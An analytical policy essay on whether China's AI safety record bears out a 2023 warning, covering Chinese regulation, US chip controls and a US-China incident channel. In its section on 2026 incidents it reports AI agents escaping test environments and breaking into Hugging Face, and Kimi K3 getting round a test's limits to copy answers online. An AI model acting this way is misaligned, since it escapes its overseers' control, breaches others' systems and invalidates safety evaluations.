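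Chinese companies already register their models, test them before release and meet regulators often, and officials could use the same system to check for dangerous capabilities. But the main regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, also censors what people read online. Drexel and Kelley worry about cover-ups in more general terms, but this agency's two roles create a specific risk. After a serious AI accident, the agency that most needed to know the facts would also have a large say in whether the public learned them.

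A general AI law might settle some of this. In July 2023 the Carnegie Endowment report predicted that China would release one in the years ahead. In August 2026 a senior Chinese diplomat told a United Nations meeting that China was accelerating its research into broader AI legislation.

### "Is it all for show?"

The Bletchley Declaration of November 2023 does little to answer Kelley's question about China's support for international standards. China and 28 other parties acknowledged the risks of frontier models, those at or near the highest level of capability, but the declaration placed no new requirements on anyone. Sheehan notes that Chinese officials had long feared being shut out of international rule-making, which was reason enough to attend the summit.

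Documents written for a domestic audience are better evidence. One is the decision that the Party's leaders adopted in July 2024 at the Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy for about five years. In it, they called for oversight systems to ensure AI safety. The Chinese word they used, *anquan*, can mean either safety or security, and officials often use it for political control. Sheehan relies on context to determine the meaning. The sentence appears in a passage on disaster relief, food and drug safety and biosecurity, while the leaders dealt with AI-generated content in a separate section. They evidently had large-scale threats to the public in mind, though they did not say which.

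Chinese regulators have since been more explicit about loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. They have addressed it in three policy frameworks, each more urgent than the last. A Reuters report, The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), describes the first two:

- In September 2024, the drafters wrote that they could not rule out a future AI that obtains resources on its own, copies itself, becomes self-aware and competes with humans for control.
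- In September 2025, they added that such a system might first make a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence. They also made preventing loss of control a principle of governance.
- In September 2026, they warned that AI had already shown a "self-accelerating trend", and that the question of whether this could exceed human control demanded vigilance.

The third quotation comes from a newspaper column, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026), which points out that the government also issued this version in English, clearly for Western readers. Kelley could fairly see that as done for show. The frameworks are also policy statements, not laws, so a company can ignore much of them.

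The May 2026 guidelines on AI agents are harder to dismiss as an effort to improve China's image abroad, because they are addressed to its own industry. Agents are systems that carry out complex tasks with little supervision. The regulator told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and named "operational loss of control" as a risk. Users are supposed to keep the final say over an agent's decisions. It is too early to tell how strictly officials will enforce the guidelines.

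In August 2024 Sheehan wrote that a Chinese counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes would be a stronger signal than tests by existing laboratories. China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association in February 2025. The Carnegie Endowment called this a significant victory for the Chinese experts who had long warned of catastrophic risks, but was unsure how much influence the association would have within China.

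Kelley's suspicion was reasonable in 2023 but is now too simple. Some Chinese officials do seem to fear losing control of AI. It is still unclear how much they would give up to prevent it, given the Party's old maxim that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security.

### Mixed signals from officials and companies

Beijing has dismissed some recent American warnings as "fearmongering", according to Thorbecke, and regards calls to slow AI down as an attempt to hold China back. In September 2026, the month of the third framework, Minister of State Security Chen Yixin also warned about AI, saying that advanced American models could threaten China's critical infrastructure.

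Confidence in the state's own power may explain part of this. Lily Kuo wrote in *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (The Straits Times, 2026, originally published in The New York Times) that Beijing could respond to a rogue AI by pulling the plug, blacking out the internet and rounding up those responsible. That might stop a system in a single Chinese data centre, but it would not stop an open-weight model that people around the world may already have copied. Chinese companies are the leading publishers of such models.

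Eric Xu, a chairman of the technology company Huawei, has wondered whether Chinese AI is advanced enough to encounter the risks that Americans talk about. He suggested that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" to feel those risks too, though he acknowledged the need for balance. His remarks are a clear example of the attitude that worried Drexel and Kelley.

Other companies have become more careful. Up to 2024, universities had done most of China's safety research, and leading companies had published relatively little. In May 2024, Zhipu became the first Chinese company to sign a set of international safety commitments, at a summit in Seoul. A recent paper by the company DeepSeek, co-written by its founder, Liang Wenfeng, warns that AI agents' behaviour can be "untrustworthy".

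### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They reached internal data and credentials. This is the most serious publicly known incident of its kind, and it resembles one of the hazards in the 2023 essay, an AI-powered cyberattack that runs out of control. It happened in the United States, and Drexel and Kelley had acknowledged that the risk of damaging failures there was high.

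The Chinese case is much milder. In August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the limits of a cybersecurity test and looked up the answers on a public website, but it attacked nobody. The American firm Frontier Security ran the test, using free testing software from Britain's AI Security Institute, as The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) and later Chinese reports make clear. Some news reports give the impression that the British government ran it.

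Frontier Security said that Kimi K3 lacked the safeguards usual in other advanced models. *Kimi K3也失控了…学霸AI逃离沙箱只为找答案*, by 衡宇 (2026) of the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, reports that the British institute rejected the firm's account of the software as "inaccurate and irresponsible" and said users have to configure it properly. The firm answered that it had used the default settings. Whoever is right, the incident is weak evidence that Chinese models are less safe, because American models have done the same and worse. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its own security tests and found that its models had also reached the open internet by mistake. In one case, a model got into a real organisation's systems.

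Drexel and Kelley's main claim was about what happens after accidents, and the American response fits their account quite well, although the incidents alone suggest they looked for danger in the wrong country. OpenAI disclosed the break-in, and Hugging Face investigated it. The Straits Times reported that Hugging Face used an open-weight Chinese model because more tightly restricted American ones had proved less useful. Business Report's *The US and China diverge*, which summarises reporting by the New York Times, describes how such incidents led American companies, employees and policymakers to discuss stronger safeguards. Drexel and Kelley expect countries to learn from accidents through disclosure, investigation and public pressure, and they say China lacks this process.

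Chinese media covered the Kimi K3 case openly within days, but that doesn't show that China lacks disaster amnesia. The business newspaper 每日经济新闻 (2026) asked in its headline, *Kimi K3“越狱”，跑到GitHub“抄答案”！是失控还是测试有漏洞？*, whether the model had escaped control or the test had a flaw. Moonshot declined to comment to its reporter. The story was easy to print because nobody was hurt and the newspaper could point out that Chinese models were much weaker at cyberattacks than American ones. An accident with Chinese victims and an embarrassed ministry would be a far better test.

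Such an accident might also be harder to hide than SARS was. Foreigners could not inspect a hospital in Guangdong in 2002, but an American firm could test Kimi K3 without Moonshot's permission because the model is openly available. Outsiders have no such access to models that Chinese companies don't publish, to what happens inside a laboratory before release, or to the Chinese military's systems.

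## What did they ask the United States to do, and would it lower the risk?

Drexel and Kelley devote most of their essay to the danger and only a few sentences to remedies. They said more in their interview that summer, where their priorities differed. Drexel returned to remedies a year later with Caleb Withers.

| Proposal | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Limit the commercial flow of easily weaponised AI research to China | Drexel and Kelley, in the essay |
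| Champion global AI safety standards | Drexel and Kelley, in the essay |
| Monitor advanced AI laboratories worldwide and plan for failures that spill over borders | Drexel and Kelley, in the essay |
| Strengthen AI safety work at home | Drexel and Kelley, in the essay |
| Restrict China's access to advanced chips | Drexel, in the interview |
| Have democracies write the standards and share lessons from their mistakes | Kelley, in the interview |
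| Plan for AI catastrophes abroad and make the United States more resilient | Drexel and Withers, in *Catalyzing Crisis* |

Only some of these measures could make an accident in China less likely. The rest would give other countries earlier warning or limit the damage.

### Restricting research

*China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* proposes limits on research that would cover what China obtains through joint ventures and investments as well as ordinary sales. The limits are meant to keep tools away from careless laboratories that could mishandle them.

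But a limit on commercial deals doesn't affect published papers or open-weight models, and much of the relevant research is already Chinese. The proposal is also better suited to preventing misuse than accidents. For example, research on letting AI agents work unsupervised could lead to a serious accident even if it has no obvious use as a weapon.

American policy now concentrates on chips. It came closest to controlling AI know-how itself in January 2025, when the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that covered the trained parameters of certain models. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule, and in November 2026 it formally removed most of it, including the category for model parameters, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

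### Restricting chips

Drexel told Joe Webster that it was worth limiting China's access to the most dangerous capabilities, and that chip restrictions were a step in that direction, though not a foolproof one. Developers need large numbers of advanced chips to train and run the most capable models. With fewer chips, Chinese companies should build weaker models, which can do less damage when something goes wrong.

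The United States has tightened these export controls since October 2022, with some reversals. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November 2026 that the most advanced chip China could buy under licence was Nvidia's second-tier H200. He said China had ordered few of them because it was trying to build its own chip industry, which he thought was "probably many years behind" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

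A Chinese company that couldn't import the best chips could still rent them in a data centre abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, or BIS (2026), issued a rule to close this gap, effective 19 November. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world if they know a data centre will use them to supply "significant" computing power to companies based in China or owned by a Chinese parent.

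The threshold is 12 million points of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 scores roughly 15,800, so about 760 of them would reach the threshold, which is a small cluster for a company training frontier models. Morrison Foerster explains that operators can't avoid the threshold by splitting the work between linked sites, and that data centres already serving Chinese customers on this scale have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS fears that buyers there might pass chips on.

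This makes the controls much harder to evade, but it doesn't cover Chinese chips in Chinese data centres or any model that already exists. Chip limits also do little about the third of Drexel's dangers, over-reliance on AI in finance or defence. The trading programs behind the 2010 flash crash, for example, were primitive by today's standards. BIS justifies the rule on national security grounds and doesn't mention accidents, so any gain in safety is a side effect.

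### Could controls make China less careful?

Drexel and Kelley argue that a challenger takes more risks than a leader. Chip controls are meant to keep China a challenger, so by this theory they could make Chinese accidents more likely. Suppose the controls cut the average harm of a Chinese accident by 30 percent. Total harm would still rise if the haste they cause increased the number of accidents by more than about 43 percent, since 0.7 × 1.43 is about 1. Nobody has good estimates of either effect.

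In *Catalyzing Crisis*, Drexel and Withers apply the point about challengers to countries that see themselves as slightly behind. By that reasoning, Beijing's sense of disadvantage could raise the overall risk, and the size of the gap matters. Controls that left China a few months behind would be the most dangerous kind, because catching up would still look possible, while controls that left it many years behind might remove the temptation to gamble.

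The evidence on how China reacts is thin and mixed. The Huawei chairman's suggestion that Chinese developers may need to speed up fits the theory, but Beijing slowed its own companies with new tests in 2023, when they were far behind. It is also unclear whether Beijing feels disadvantaged. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington wanted AI talks because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand, though state media have good reason to project confidence.

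Supporters of controls can answer that an American lead gives American companies time to be careful. Bessent called the lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers use in cyberattacks, and two CNAS researchers, Michelle Nie and Daniel Remler, have urged Washington to lengthen it. But the time only helps if American companies use it for safety, and President Trump called off the May signing of his order on testing AI models because he wanted to protect the lead.

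Chip controls probably limit what Chinese laboratories can build over the next few years. Whether they lower the risk of an accident depends on how Chinese companies respond, which is a good reason to combine the controls with measures that make Chinese developers safer at any level of capability.

### Standards without enforcement

In the interview, Drexel was rather pessimistic about standards. He said the West had struggled to establish norms even for social media, and he didn't expect China to follow AI norms without solid verification, which might come too late to be useful. Kelley replied that a standard still provides a yardstick.

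A standard for judging China's conduct lowers the risk only if outsiders can see that conduct and the Chinese government cares what they think. The government may care because, according to Drexel, China badly wants the world to see it as a leader in AI, including in AI regulation. Making the conduct visible to outsiders is much harder.

American diplomacy has moved away from the essay's proposal. At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi Jinping urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). Kelley had suspected that China's support for standards was for show, but this is unlikely to be tested soon because the United States is opposed.

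The two presidents did agree on one norm, which Bessent described as always having humans take part in military decisions that involve AI. He said AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". This is close to a recommendation in *Catalyzing Crisis* that the United States and its allies build on their work on norms for autonomous weapons and nuclear command.

It has two weaknesses. An outsider has no obvious way to check whether an officer made a decision or just approved what a machine proposed, which is Drexel's point about verification. The word "major" also leaves out smaller actions that could escalate. CNAS's *The U.S. and China Need Ground Rules for AI Dangers* (2022) noted that shipboard defence systems, unlike nuclear command, don't need a human decision. If one of them misidentified a routine incident at sea as an attack and fired, that shot could start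 a major operation, though it would hardly count as one itself.

### What outsiders can learn about Chinese laboratories

Monitoring is the proposal that deals most directly with cover-ups, because it would let other governments learn of a problem without relying on Chinese officials. As a precedent, Drexel and Kelley cite US monitoring of Chinese biological laboratories, nuclear reactors and space operations for the risk of accidents. They don't explain how monitoring would work for AI. Satellites can photograph a rocket launch, and radiation drifts across borders, but from outside a data centre, a dangerous training run looks like any other work.

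Open-weight models are a partial substitute. Testers can test how well one writes malicious code or answers questions about pathogens, how easily a user could remove its safeguards, and whether it stays within its limits when it works as an agent. Others can repeat the tests, which matters when a result is disputed, as it was with Kimi K3.

Such tests are good evidence about a product but not about the laboratory that made it, because they can't reveal what went wrong during training, whether staff raised concerns or what managers did about them. They also come late, after a company has published the model and nobody can recall the copies.

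The amount of work is also a problem, because China has nearly 1,000 large language models, according to a Bloomberg Intelligence figure that Thorbecke cites. She also cites Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who argues that many in the West underestimate China's progress towards AI systems that improve themselves, partly because Chinese researchers describe the work in different terms. If Qian is right, some of the most useful monitoring would be reading what Chinese scientists already publish.

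### The incident channel

At their Washington summit in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed on something closer to an early-warning system. The White House announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese texts, which are almost identical apart from the name. *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from China's state news agency, Xinhua, gives the same terms. Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries.

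Bessent said that either government should be able to warn the other quickly of a serious incident involving one of its own models. The official texts contain much less. Berkowitz noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it was unclear which incidents would count. By mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or how the government receiving an alert should respond, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Christopher LaRoche warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one country could misread a technical failure as an attack.

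A working channel would help most in that case. If a Chinese AI agent escaped a test and broke into an American power company, Beijing could call promptly to tell the company's engineers what they were dealing with and persuade Washington not to retaliate.

A crisis line would help only if someone in Beijing knew about the accident and was willing to admit it. Local officials might have hidden it from their superiors. Beijing might also refuse to talk, as it did during the 2023 crisis over a Chinese spy balloon, when, Thorbecke recalls, it declined a Pentagon call on a crisis line. China was the embarrassed party then, as it would be after a Chinese AI accident.

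The channel can still be useful. It requires few resources, and Beijing has more reason to answer when its own networks are also in danger. Officials are also more likely to use a channel they already know. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before they face an AI crisis.

### Direct cooperation

A 2022 commentary on CNAS's site, which predates the essay, called for joint US-Chinese steps on AI accidents, especially in the armed forces, where commanders act under pressure and with little information. It acknowledged that each side distrusted the other. Retired Chinese military leaders saw the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI as a bad-faith attempt to avoid negotiating on autonomous weapons. American observers doubted China's sincerity because it wanted to ban only weapons that kill indiscriminately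 and that nobody can recall after launch.

Thorbecke wants companies and researchers to exchange safety information directly, because a hotline is used only after something has gone wrong and regulators may not keep up with the technology. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests governments could begin with technical information that reveals nothing sensitive. Experts cited in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) consider cybersecurity a promising subject because both countries are vulnerable.

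Kelley, by contrast, spoke of sharing lessons among the United States and its allies, but didn't mention sharing them with China. That is an odd omission if the worst accidents will happen in Chinese laboratories, since those laboratories most need the lessons. Some safety work, such as a detailed test of whether a model can help design a pathogen, also shows people how to do harm, and the essay's limits on research would rightly cover it. But methods for containing agents, or an honest account of how a model escaped a test, would greatly help a careless developer while giving little help to an attacker.

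Chinese engineers would also need permission to talk. Kelley herself reports that people who reveal failures in China face harassment, so Americans might do most of the sharing in any exchange. Even so, an exchange would reduce the danger at its source, which most of the other proposals could not do.

Negotiators have tried to keep safety separate from the contest over chips. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the September proposal left out export controls. But the separation is fragile. The rule on remote access took effect the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the new curbs to test the détente.

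### Preparing at home

The United States could follow Drexel and Withers' advice to plan for AI catastrophes abroad without Beijing's cooperation, which is a great advantage. If an accident in China disrupted markets or infected American computers, working backups would limit the damage whether or not anyone told the truth about the cause. Their CNAS report also asks federal agencies to study what happens when AI enters risky fields such as finance and nuclear command, and it calls for better testing of the large models that other products depend on. But making America more resilient would not protect the people in China nearest the accident.

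The essay has only one sentence on safety work in the United States, which is too little. Drexel and Kelley fear that Chinese developers will steal American models and remove their safeguards. If they are right, an American company that protects its models from theft also lowers the risk in China, without adding to Beijing's sense of grievance.
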